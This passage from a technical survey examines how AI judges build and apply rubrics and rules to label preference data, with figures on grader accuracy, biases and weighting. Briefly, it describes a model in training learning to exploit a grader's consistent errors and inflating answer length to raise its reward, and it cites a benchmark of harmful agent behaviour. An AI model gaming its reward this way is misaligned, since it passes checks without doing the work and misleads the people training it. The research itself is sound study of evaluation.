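| All 100 rules | 93.9 | 81.6 | 95.6 |
| Five rules chosen by the Rule Adapter | 95.1 | 91.2 | 93.2 |

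The benchmark has four sets of prompts that a model should refuse, and the "questions to refuse" column shows the set with the largest differences. The last column covers harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

The Rule Adapter had the highest score on the benchmark's safety ranking in January 2025 and, according to the published version, *RuleAdapter* (2025), still had it in May. However, it beat using all 100 rules by only about nine of the 740 pairs. The adapter's model got 13 more pairs right among the questions to refuse and six fewer among the safe prompts. Li, Gao and colleagues also chose the number of rules and the value of γ by how well each setting scored on this same benchmark, which tends to inflate the winning setting's score.

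The fall on safe prompts seems to come from the labels. The reward model scored 94.0 on these prompts after one pass through the 1,000 pairs, 93.2 after two, 91.6 after three and 90.0 after four. With more training on the adapter's labels, it more often rated a refusal above an answer when answering was right.

Choosing the rules with the largest differences could also favour odd rules, and the tests of γ give some evidence on this. With γ at 0.1, the method picks rules almost entirely by the size of the difference, and the overall score was 93.4, about the same as with five random rules. With γ at 2, the score averaged 94.9 over two training runs, and with γ at 10, where relevance dominates, it fell to 92.6. The scores in between don't rise smoothly, so some of the variation is noise.

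The published examples show what goes wrong. In one, a user asks for trending pet topics for a short video. The five rules with the largest gaps concern mental well-being, trust, privacy, critical thinking, and the balance between innovation and safety. The animal welfare rule is the most relevant, but both answers satisfy it. Even if the privacy rule had the lowest relevance for this prompt, it would total 0.75, against 0.56 for animal welfare. It is sensible to leave out a rule that can't separate the answers. It is harder to justify using privacy to choose between two lists of pet topics, although one list does mention pet cameras.

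In another example, the user asks the chatbot to answer like Chandler, the sarcastic character from *Friends*. One answer is cheerful, and the other complains about "another person who wants to talk to me". The three rules with the largest gaps all reward politeness, so the judge prefers the cheerful answer. None of the five rules covers which answer sounds more like Chandler.

Noise in the grader's scores makes odd choices of rules more likely. Suppose two answers are equally good on every rule, but random error in the grader produces differences with a standard deviation of 0.2. The five largest of 100 such differences would average about 0.45, not far below the gaps of 0.53 to 0.61 in the pet example. A bigger pool gives the method more chances to pick a rule whose gap is only error. A team could check by grading the chosen rules a second time with reworded instructions and discarding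 those whose gap disappears. The adapter's pool is meant for safety, so ordinary requests like these test it outside its main purpose, although its makers' own data included such requests. The makers also used the adapter to relabel human preference data.

### A separate rubric for every prompt

A rubric written for one prompt needs no classifier and can test for exactly what the user wanted, such as whether a reply sounds like Chandler. Leng, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Praetor*, built an evaluator that accepts custom criteria for each case. But each prompt then needs at least one more piece of generated text, which has to be reviewed. For *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test of how models behave under pressure, people reviewed every machine-generated scenario, and each scenario has its own pass and fail criteria. Human review is practical for a test set, but not for 130,000 checklists.

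The typical error is a rubric biased by the case it describes. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents for harmful behaviour in 35 scenarios, used GPT-5 mini as the judge, with a misalignment rubric tailored to each scenario and a general rubric for the agent's reasoning. A comparison with a human expert showed that the judge often read neutral phrases as malicious, which the paper attributes to how the specifications framed the case. With the general rubric, the judge instead sometimes mistook a factual summary for a justification.

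Criteria can also be slanted in the user's favour. For the prompt "give me a malware program in C++", a model may write criteria that require the program to compile and to be in C++, and a polite refusal fails both. A system that writes a separate rubric for each prompt therefore still needs a shared policy for deciding when to refuse. One sensible approach is to use fixed categories or attributes to decide whether to refuse or comply, and to write a separate rubric only for prompts that deserve a full answer.

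### Prompts that fit two scenarios or none

Overlap between categories does no harm when both call for the same response. In Mu and colleagues' policy, a note on the origin of a slur in a book of criminal slang is an example for both criminal advice and hate speech. The policy calls for compliance in both cases, so the judge reaches the same verdict whichever category the prompt is assigned to.

Categories can conflict. The same policy allows a story in which the main character commits suicide and calls for a soft refusal when someone asks for a painless method. A request for a story that describes such a method in detail fits both categories, but a classifier with non-overlapping categories has to pick one. If the classifier assigns attributes instead, the rule writers can settle the conflict in advance, such as by letting a request for a method override a fictional framing. A judge that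 labels pairs can also apply both rule sets and keep the pair only if both give it the same label.

Auto-J has a scenario called "others" for prompts that fit nowhere else, and its classifier chooses this scenario when it is unsure. It was the largest scenario in the classifier's test set, with 79 of 623 prompts. General criteria are a reasonable fallback for an unusual writing task. They are riskier for prompts near a sensitive topic, where the judge must first determine whether the chatbot should answer at all.

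The attribute-based labeller instead abstains when no rule can rank a refusal against a substantive answer. This happens when a prompt is close to a sensitive subject but outside the listed topics, as with gambling. It also happens with a plain question on a sensitive topic, with no special framing and no request for a method, which could include "What is ransomware?" These cases make up 40 of the 320 combinations. Abstaining keeps bad labels out of the data, but it also leaves the trained model without guidance on borderline questions, where over-refusal is most likely. Counting abstentions by topic would show the rule writers where they need another rule.

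## Checking one rule on one answer

After determining which rules apply, the judge uses code, a language model or both to check whether each proposition is true of each answer.

### Code or a language model

Code should check every rule it can, because language models make mistakes even on simple questions. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade answers to IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can verify, such as a ban on commas. The models gave the right verdict on 81% to 91% of the instructions. GPT-5, which was among the best, misjudged about one in eleven.

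Many propositions need both methods. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, separated the two kinds of work while training a Huawei system that answers questions about images. They use code wherever a value in the answer can be compared with a known target. The value may be a piece of text, a mathematical expression, a time, a list or a position in the image. A language model decides the rest, such as whether an answer expresses the same idea as a reference in different words. About 61% of their criteria went to code. Applied to ordinary chatbot answers, the division looks like this:

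| Proposition | What checks it |
|---|---|
| The answer has at most 100 words | Code |
| The program in the answer passes its tests | Code |
| The answer gives the train's departure time as 16:15 | A language model finds the time, and code compares it |
| The answer agrees in meaning with a reference answer | A language model |
| The refusal criticises the user | A language model |

For the train time, the language model copies out the time given in the answer without seeing the target. If it saw the target, it might copy "16:15" from there when the answer had left the time out. Yu and colleagues also forbid having the model judge whether a whole description is correct and then using code to check that it replied "true", because the code would add nothing to the model's decision.

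A test of these precautions used 1,000 deliberately bad answers. Some contained long reasoning but no final answer, and the full system wrongly gave them credit 11.5% of the time. The figure was 15.1% without the code comparison and 15.7% when the model could see everything, including the target. All three versions stayed near 95% accuracy on ordinary answers, so testing only on those would have missed the difference.

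A language model can also write the checking code. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) have a model classify each part of an instruction as being about logic, such as a required keyword, or meaning, such as a positive tone. The model then writes a short Python program to check each logical part. If the program crashes, the model gets three attempts to repair it. If those fail, a language model checks that part directly.

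A checking program can run without errors and still count the wrong thing, which is harder to notice than a crash. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gives the example of an answer with five sentences of prose and a block of code. The checker treated the full stops inside the code as sentence endings and counted eight sentences. Removing code blocks before counting fixes this, but someone has to look at the checker's verdicts to discover the problem.

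### The gold set and the tuning loop

Mu and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each proposition that needs a language model to judge it. The prompt describes the policy, gives a few examples and asks for only "yes" or "no". The system converts the probabilities that the grader gives to those two words into a probability that the proposition is true. Mu and colleagues kept the questions narrow because they had seen language models do better at spotting an apology than at rating an answer against a whole policy.

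To tune the prompts they built a gold set of 518 answers, of which 268 were for prompts that call for compliance, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft refusals. A language model wrote the answers, with enough variety to cover the different propositions, and the researchers labelled every proposition by hand. They then worked on one proposition at a time:

1. Run the current prompt on the gold set.
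2. Compare the grader's verdicts with the researchers' labels.
3. Read the mistakes and look for what the prompt left unclear.
4. Revise the prompt and run it again.

Reaching high accuracy often took a few rounds. The human labels are essential to this loop. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics until several models agreed on them, without human labels, made the models agree more with one another but no more with people.

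Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes. The largest was comparable to GPT-4, and the others used about 0.5%, 0.1% and 0.001% of its training compute.

| Accuracy on the gold set | Extra small | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over all propositions | 43.8% | 68.1% | 74.8% | 93.6% |
| "Uses threatening language" | 2.9% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 99.6% |
| "States an inability to comply" | 5.6% | 94.4% | 29.1% | 98.3% |

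The researchers tuned their prompts on this same gold set, so accuracy on new answers may be somewhat lower. The smallest grader did worse on average than a coin toss. Few answers in the set contain threats, so the smallest grader, which scored 2.9% on threatening language, seems to have answered "yes" almost every time. The small grader could have reached its 97.6% by answering "no" almost every time, without being able to recognise a threat.

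Cohen's kappa corrects for this problem. If p_o is the share of cases on which grader and human agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance given how often each says "yes", then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A perfect grader has a kappa of 1, and a grader that always says "no" has a kappa of 0, however high its accuracy.

### How today's graders compare

Current graders do about as well as the large 2024 grader on clear propositions, and often worse on questions that need expertise. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model, agreed with human annotators on 89.3% of 664 criteria (kappa 0.76). In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on an average of 79.4% of criteria for legal tasks (kappa 0.59).

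Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three fast, inexpensive models in September 2026: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models matched teaching assistants' verdicts on 76% to 79% of criteria for students' chemistry answers. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, they matched the human majority on 70% to 80%. They received the criteria without examples or tuning, so the comparison with Mu and colleagues' tuned prompts is uneven. Training on the task raised the per-criterion accuracy of Yu and colleagues' grader from 71.7% to 95.0%, partly because the grader learned to produce output in the right form.

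A grader's accuracy depends as much on the difficulty of the case as on the choice of model. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,486 criteria on which four models first disagreed. If the four agreed after judging the criterion separately, the case went into an easy set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models judged it, and the case went into a hard set if those two agreed. Each grader's score is the average of its accuracy on the "yes" cases and on the "no" cases, so a grader that always gives the same reply scores 50%. The best graders scored about 90% on the easy set. On the hard set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 56%, GPT-5.1 72%, Gemini 3 Pro 83% and o3 85%. However, o3 was one of the two models that settled the hard cases, which probably helped its score. People agreed with the benchmark's labels on only 85% of a sample, so small differences between the top scores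 mean little.

Subjective criteria are harder for models to judge, even after allowing for disagreement among people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three human raters. On a rubric with verifiable answers, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among people. On two subjective rubrics, it was 58% and 66% as high.

### How errors add up

A verdict on one answer usually depends on several propositions. If a grader judges each of five propositions correctly 94% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all five right about 73% of the time (0.94⁵). A pair of answers requires ten judgements, and the grader gets all ten right only about 54% of the time.

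A grader's errors on different criteria often aren't independent. Yu and colleagues' trained grader judged 95.0% of criteria correctly, with an average of 3.15 criteria per answer. If its errors were independent, it would have judged every criterion correctly on about 85% of answers, but it did so on 87.3%. The gap was much wider for the untrained grader, with about 35% expected and 51.9% observed. Part of the gap arises because some answers had fewer criteria than others, but its size suggests that errors cluster on the same answers.

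A long or sarcastic answer can confuse a grader on many propositions at once. Propositions also overlap, so a grader that reads "reprehensible" as neutral may miss both the criticism and the insult. When the grader checks a whole list in one reply, a single formatting mistake can spoil several verdicts.

Many misreadings also leave the label unchanged. In the malware example, if the grader wrongly decides that answer A cites a policy, A drops from "ideal" to "minimum acceptable style", which is still above B's "unacceptable". Mu and colleagues measured how often their combined reward, which added the rule scores to an ordinary reward model's score, ranked a worse answer above the ideal one. With the small grader, whose mean accuracy was only 68.1%, this happened in 0.85% of comparisons for hard refusals and 17.3% for prompts that called for compliance. With the large grader, the figures were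 0.28% and 1.5%. The low rates for refusals are less surprising given that the researchers fitted the weights to each grader's probabilities and the test answers differed in deliberate ways.

Clustered errors raise the share of answers with no mistakes, but they can do more harm in training. Thousands of correctly labelled pairs can outweigh the wrong labels if a grader misses insults at random. But a grader that misses every sarcastic insult consistently labels such insults as acceptable, and a model in training may learn to exploit that error.

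Pan and colleagues found that graders were more accurate when asked about one proposition at a time than when given a whole checklist, and that asking for reasons before the verdict also helped. For the three graders that Rao and Callison-Burch tested, asking separate questions cost between 1.2 and 1.8 times as much as sending the whole rubric in one request.

### Order of presentation

A model that compares two answers side by side may favour an answer because it comes first or second. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this position bias in 21 models using MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that human experts had compared. Each model saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased model would have picked each position half the time. The bias, measured as the distance from one half, ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which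 picked one position about 69% of the time.

Qwen 3 8B was also highly repeatable. When Norman and colleagues ran the same comparisons again, its agreement with itself was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a position bias of 0.125. A team that only reran its prompts would have approved both judges. Consistency is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable regardless of what the answers contained.

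The test for position bias is to swap the two answers and count how many verdicts change. The test should include difficult pairs, because Llama 3.3 70B changed 7.7% of its verdicts on MT-Bench but 25.3% on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. The usual remedy is to run both orders and treat a contradiction as a tie, as Pombal and colleagues did in their pairwise tests. A grader that checks one answer at a time avoids this problem. The order of its reply options could still sway it, and Rao and Callison-Burch shuffled those options for their language-model graders.

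### Length

Earlier studies found that model judges often preferred longer answers regardless of quality. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this. In all 21 models, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011. They used a single prompt for comparing pairs and warn that other rubrics might give different results. The correlation also can't separate any bias from real differences in quality between long and short answers.

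A more direct test is to pad an answer with a paragraph that repeats its content, then grade it again. The verdict on a proposition shouldn't change unless the proposition concerns brevity or repetition. If it does change, the prompt can include an instruction to ignore repeated material, with a padded answer as an example.

Rules can reward length even when the grader is fair. "Mentions the main causes of the war" is easier to satisfy in ten paragraphs than in two, and the rules Wang and Xiong extracted favoured longer answers until they added the word "concisely". Where length matters, a separate proposition can set a word limit that code can check.

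### Preference for a model's own text

Models also tend to be lenient with text that they or related models wrote. To measure this, Pombal and colleagues took answers that had failed a criterion and counted how often a grader wrongly passed them. They divided the rate for the grader's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

On IFEval, Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 1.30, so it was 30% more likely to pass a failed answer if the answer was its own. Most of the twelve ratios on IFEval were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The effect was much stronger on LiveCodeBench, where graders had to say whether a program would pass a given test, and GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was right on 97% of verdicts overall, so it seldom passed other models' failing code, which makes a large ratio easier to reach. When Pombal and colleagues compared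 answers of similar difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. On HealthBench, after adjusting for its general strictness, GPT-5 scored its own answers over 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five models did. Llama 4 Maverick graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers.

Any team can run the same test on propositions that code can settle, since code can supply the known failures with little effort. The simplest remedy is to use a grader from a different model family than the one that wrote the answers. This matters most when different models wrote the two answers in a pair, because leniency toward one of them can reverse the label. If the same model wrote both, much of the leniency should cancel out. Criteria that describe faults need extra care, because Pombal and colleagues found that such criteria made self-preference worse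 on HealthBench. Checking criteria separately produced less self-preference than choosing between two answers, but slightly more than checking the whole list at once.

### When a panel of graders helps

If three graders are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. But graders from different companies tend to share their errors. Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 wrong verdicts in which Jev, a model that returns probabilities without writing any text, was most confident. The three language-model graders gave the same wrong verdict as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors had been independent. No panel's middle verdict clearly beat the best single grader in any of the tests. Where several people had rated one of the 84 cases, they had usually disagreed too, so some of these shared errors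 may be defensible readings of an unclear case.

Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a panel is better used to find doubtful cases. Four graders were right 96.6% of the time when they all agreed, but when they disagreed, the majority was right only 69.5% of the time, less often than the best single grader (79.9%). Having two stronger models read the graders' reasons, and accepting only verdicts on which both agreed, raised accuracy on disputed cases to 85.4%. A judge that labels pairs can keep the unanimous verdicts and send the others to a person or drop them.

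Dropping verdicts on which two judges disagree can remove a lot of data. In *Autorubric* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash disagreed on 21.5% of 2,793 verdicts. They disagreed most on the least important criteria, so a team could save money by requiring agreement only on propositions that can decide a label.

Panels also reduce self-preference. A committee of five models from different families was at least as accurate on IFEval as its members and less biased toward their own answers, though Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained. The members' quality mattered more than the variety of families.

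A panel is more useful when its members judge different qualities. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* used ten graders with separate rubrics for qualities such as truthfulness and clarity. The best single grader explained 35.3% of the variation in the target ratings, a plain average of the ten graders' scores explained 49.8%, and a learned combination explained 57.8%. The target ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, such as a professor and a child, so the gain could differ with ratings from real people.

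## Scoring an answer on several dimensions

Once the grader has finished, the judge has several scores for each answer and must turn them into one preference. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and the judge scores two explanations from 1 to 5 on three dimensions:

| Dimension | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 3 |
| Clarity | 2 | 4 |
| Brevity | 3 | 4 |

If the judge kept only the averages, 3.3 for A and 3.7 for B, nobody could see that B won despite being less accurate. Keeping the separate scores preserves the reason for the label. It also lets a team give accuracy more weight later by recalculating the averages, whereas with only overall marks it would have to grade every answer again.

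UltraFeedback (2023) is an early large example of this approach. According to *Seeing the Forest and the Trees*, it has about 64,000 prompts, with detailed scores and critiques from GPT-4. Its rubrics cover truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. Because the rubrics are separate, *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* could later reuse all four as a baseline for its panel of ten graders.

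A preference pair records only one winner, so the judge has to combine the scores. The most cautious method is to prefer an answer only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. No set of positive weights could reverse such a preference, but the method leaves many pairs undecided, including A and B. If scores on different dimensions were independent and never tied, one answer would win on every dimension 25% of the time with three dimensions and 6% of the time with five. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, which leaves fewer pairs undecided. If scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every two dimensions, one answer would win on all five a third of the time.

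### Weighted sums and a sensitivity check

A weighted sum can rank almost every pair. If s_i is an answer's score on dimension i and w_i is that dimension's share of the weight, the total is

$$S = \sum_i w_i s_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

With equal weights, B wins. Now give accuracy a weight of a and split the rest equally between clarity and brevity. A is 2 points ahead on accuracy, 2 behind on clarity and 1 behind on brevity, so its lead is

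$$S_A - S_B = 2a - 2\cdot\frac{1-a}{2} - \frac{1-a}{2} = 3.5a - 1.5$$

A wins if accuracy has more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the weight. Two teams that gave accuracy 40% and 45% would train on opposite labels, although few people could justify choosing one weight over the other.

A sensitivity check can find such cases by recomputing the winner under a range of reasonable weights. B wins whenever accuracy has less than a third of the weight, and A wins whenever it has more than half. In between, the label depends on how clarity and brevity share the rest, with more weight on brevity favoring A. The same check can vary the scores to see whether a grading error would change the label. If the grader had given A a 3 for clarity instead of a 2, equal weights would have produced a tie. The team can check a whole dataset this way without any new grading and get a list of pairs that a person should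 look at.

### Where the weights come from

*Rubrics as Rewards* calls the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Each criterion gets a yes-or-no verdict and one of four weights: 1.0 for essential points, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. The sum is then divided by the total weight, which makes long and short rubrics comparable but can't change the order of two answers to the same prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a variant that gives faults negative weights and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. Two bad answers can then tie at 0 even if one is much worse. In both versions, an answer can make up for missing an essential point (1.0) by meeting four optional ones (1.2).

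Many systems weight every criterion equally, so a wrong answer can beat a correct one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers about the capital of France. One correctly names Paris. The other gets the capital wrong but wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing, and so meets more criteria.

One way to weight the criteria is to ask a language model which of two matters more for the prompt, for every pair and in both orders. The more important criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The final weights are the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, a standard way to get one set of weights from comparisons that may be inconsistent. Ten criteria take at least 90 questions, but the same weights can be used for every answer to that prompt.

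In the Paris example, suppose accuracy is more important than the heading and the closing, which are equally important. If accuracy counts three times as much as each of the others, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct answer wins by 0.6 to 0.4. If it counts twice as much, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the answers tie. Someone still has to choose this multiple, and the choice can decide the label. Even so, Yang and colleagues report that their weights outperformed equal weights on six preference benchmarks.

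Other evidence suggests that weights often matter less than the criteria. When *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, neither a more elaborate weighting scheme nor a hierarchy of criteria consistently improved results. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, removing the importance labels raised the trained model's score on HealthBench from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

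Learning weights from data has also helped less than it first appears. In *Approximating Human Preferences*, the best learned combination of ten graders explained 8 percentage points more of the variation in the target ratings than a plain average did. But a simple linear fit gained 4.6 of those points, apparently just by rescaling the average, which can't change which of two answers scores higher. If so, more than half of the gain makes no difference to preference labels. A second learned combination, which did almost as well, gave very little importance to harmlessness. Harmlessness predicts little if few answers in the data are harmful, but a judge that adopted those weights would barely penalise a harmful answer.

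### Equal weights with unequal influence

Setting equal weights doesn't guarantee that criteria have equal influence. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied graders that return a continuous score, the logarithm of the probability of "yes" minus the logarithm of the probability of "no". If D_k is an answer's score on criterion k, the gap Δ_k is the average score of answers that truly meet the criterion minus the average score of those that don't:

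$$\Delta_k = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{met}}(D_k) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unmet}}(D_k)$$

The criterion's real influence is its weight multiplied by this gap. With Mistral-7B as the grader, the gaps averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so gaps of 30 and 10 would not be unusual. Under equal weights, an answer that meets one criterion with a gap of 30 scores higher than an answer that meets two others with gaps of 10 each.

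Rescaling every criterion to the same gap made the results worse. Fan and colleagues counted how often the total score put a whole group of answers in the right order, defined by how many criteria each answer truly met. The order was right for 75.3% of groups with the raw scores and 70.3% with the rescaled ones, even though the rescaling used the true verdicts. This is partly because dividing by a small gap magnifies the grader's noise on that criterion.

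Rounding each score to yes or no was far worse, at 31.4%, partly because it creates many ties. Probabilities did almost as well as raw scores, at 74.6%, so a judge should add up its grader's probabilities without rounding them first. Fan and colleagues' own method caps how far any one criterion can separate two answers, based on the typical high and low scores in the group. It gave the best rankings of the methods they compared.

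### Dimensions that overlap

Overlap can also give one quality more influence than intended. If the example had a fourth dimension called "correctness", and the grader gave it the same scores as accuracy, A would have 15 points and B would have 14 with equal weights. The label would change from B to A because accuracy would be counted twice, raising its share of the weight from a third to a half.

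Yang and colleagues give a less obvious case, in which an answer that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative answer whose recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria. Comparing the importance of criteria doesn't fully solve this double counting. If the model detects that two criteria overlap and rates them equally important, they get equal weights and the judge still counts both.

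Correlations between criteria can suggest where they overlap. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) used five criteria that were meant to be distinct, but across 210 attempts the correlations between them ranged from 0.45 to 0.74. The paper estimates that the five criteria measure two or three underlying qualities. It also found that each criterion still added information to some decisions about whether to accept an answer, so a high correlation alone doesn't justify removing a criterion.

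Criteria can also correlate because good answers tend to be good in many ways. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method from exam scoring that treats each criterion like an exam question and estimates one underlying quality for each answer. That quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the dependence between pairs of verdicts. Overlapping wording may explain some of the remainder.

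A rule writer can tell the two causes apart by trying to write an answer that meets one criterion and fails the other. This is easy for accuracy and clarity, since an accurate answer can be unclear, but impossible for accuracy and correctness. When the attempt fails, the simplest fix is to merge the criteria or to average their scores and add only the average to the total.

This agreement between dimensions may also explain why changing the weights often has little effect. If one answer is better on nearly every dimension, it will get the higher total under almost any weights. The weights matter for pairs like A and B, where each answer is better on some dimensions.

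### Diminishing returns, bonuses and penalties

A plain weighted sum treats an improvement from 1 to 2 as equal to one from 4 to 5. A team that would rather fix weak points than perfect strong ones can use a sum with diminishing returns, for example by taking the square root of each score before adding:

$$S = \sum_i w_i \sqrt{s_i}$$

Raising clarity from 2 to 4 now adds 0.59, while raising accuracy from 3 to 5 adds only 0.50. A therefore wins only if accuracy gets about 46% of the weight, up from 43%. The judge has to take the square root of each dimension's score separately. Taking the square root of the total would leave every label unchanged, because the larger total would still have the larger root.

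Another option is to separate what an answer must do from what would be nice and what would be a fault. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, divide criteria into required, bonus and penalty groups, and compute

$$r = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{req}}(s) + \alpha\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{bonus}}(s) - \beta\,\operatorname{mean}_{\text{pen}}(1-s)$$

Here s is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and α and β set the size of the bonus and penalty. Suppose α is 0.2, β is 0.5, and a rubric has four required criteria, two bonus criteria and two faults to avoid. An answer that meets three requirements, earns one bonus and commits one fault gets 0.75 + 0.10 − 0.25 = 0.60.

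When a judge compares two answers to the same prompt, subtracting 0.25 for each fault gives the same gap between their scores as adding 0.25 for each fault avoided. So although the formula is meant to punish faults without rewarding their absence, for labelling pairs it is an ordinary weighted sum in which each requirement is worth 0.25, each bonus 0.10 and each avoided fault 0.25. These weights also depend on the size of each group, so adding two more bonus criteria would halve the value of the existing ones.

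Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B by direct reward on about 900 prompts, each with 10 to 40 criteria written by experts. The average share of criteria it met on new prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, close to the 73.9% of an untrained model about 60 times its size. This gain, from a single training run, is evidence for counting good criteria equally. The experiment did not test bonuses or penalties, since every criterion was required and α and β were set to zero.

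### Fitted and hand-set weights in Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues had a further reason to care about weights. They added their rule scores to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness, and that model didn't separate ideal refusals from rude ones or from answers with disallowed content. The rule scores had to be large enough to correct it. For a prompt p and an answer c, the total is

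$$R_{\text{tot}}(p,c) = R_{\text{rm}}(p,c) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

R_rm is the helpfulness score. Each φ_i is either the grader's probability that a proposition is true or the probability that the answer belongs to one of the five classes, such as "ideal". The class probabilities are calculated from the grader's probabilities for the relevant propositions. For hard refusals, the model has 20 of these inputs, each with its own weight.

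To fit the weights, a language model wrote four answers to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that calls for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with the disallowed content. The written rules put the answers in order, and the fitting procedure looks for weights that reproduce it. For a better answer c_a and a worse one c_b, it minimises the hinge loss:

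$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_b) - R_{\text{tot}}(p,c_a)\big)$$

The loss is zero when the better answer leads by at least one point. It is 0.6 when that answer leads by 0.4, and 1.5 when it trails by 0.5. With so few weights, fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category are enough for a low error rate. The fitted weights can't show what people want, because the written rules determine which answer counts as better.

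The researchers also tried setting the weights by hand. They gave 1 to ideal answers, 1/3 to those with minimum acceptable style, −1/3 to unacceptable and illogical ones, and −1 to disallowed ones. In a second version they multiplied all five values by ten. The results for a medium-sized model were:

| Source of the safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Hard refusals in the ideal style |
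|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Rules, hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
| Rules, hand-set weights × 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Human labels | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |

(In the paper's table of raw results, the headings for unsafe content and over-refusal appear to be swapped. The figures here follow its text.)

Hand-set weights made the model somewhat safer but led it to refuse more harmless requests. With the smaller set of weights, the model learned almost nothing of the right style. Under that set, an ideal refusal earns only two-thirds of a point more than one with a minor flaw, and the helpfulness score can probably outweigh that difference. Multiplying the weights by ten raises the difference to 6.7 points. The scale matters only when the judge adds the rule scores to another score, because multiplying all the rule scores by ten doesn't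 change how they rank a pair on their own. A team that mixes rules with a reward model should therefore check the combined ranking on test answers before training, as Mu and colleagues did.

### Letting a model combine the scores

Implicit aggregation avoids choosing weights by giving the whole rubric to a language model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the model sees the prompt, the answer and all the criteria with their importance labels, and returns one mark from 1 to 10. This did better overall than the weighted sum, which the paper calls potentially brittle. The rubric still helps when the model does the weighing. After training with implicit aggregation, a model scored 32.0% on HealthBench, compared with 23.9% after training on overall marks from a judge that had no rubric. (Neither judge had a reference answer to work from.)

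*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), on a medical language model, gives a more detailed comparison. The developers trained the model for 200 steps with each method and tested it on two versions of HealthBench, with and without an adjustment for the length of its answers:

| Aggregation during training | Hard | Hard, adjusted for length | Professional | Professional, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
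| Explicit | 56.2 | 3.8 | 68.3 | 44.6 |
| Implicit | 50.5 | 31.9 | 64.1 | 53.5 |

With explicit aggregation, the model met more of the positive criteria (89.6% compared with 72.9%), but its answers grew to about twice the length. The report suggests that a weighted sum keeps rising with every extra criterion met, whereas a model giving one overall mark, as in implicit aggregation, stops raising it once further material no longer changes its judgement. The developers chose implicit aggregation for their final training. Both experiments used direct reward, where a model can keep adding material to raise its score. The pressure towards length may be weaker with preference pairs, but the model will still learn to write longer answers if the weighted sum favours them in most pairs.

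*Seeing the Forest and the Trees* points out that implicit aggregation prevents researchers from seeing the model's score for each criterion or adjusting the weights, and that the order of the criteria in the prompt can affect the result. Without those scores and weights, the sensitivity check for A and B would be impossible. A judge could use both methods, recording a verdict on each criterion as well as an overall mark. If the two disagreed, the weights, the overall mark or the rubric would need attention.

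### Training on one dimension at a time

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, sort HealthBench criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. Each stage of training rewards only one class, and the stages alternate, so the reward is not a fixed sum across classes. Within a class, the criteria are still combined in a weighted average.

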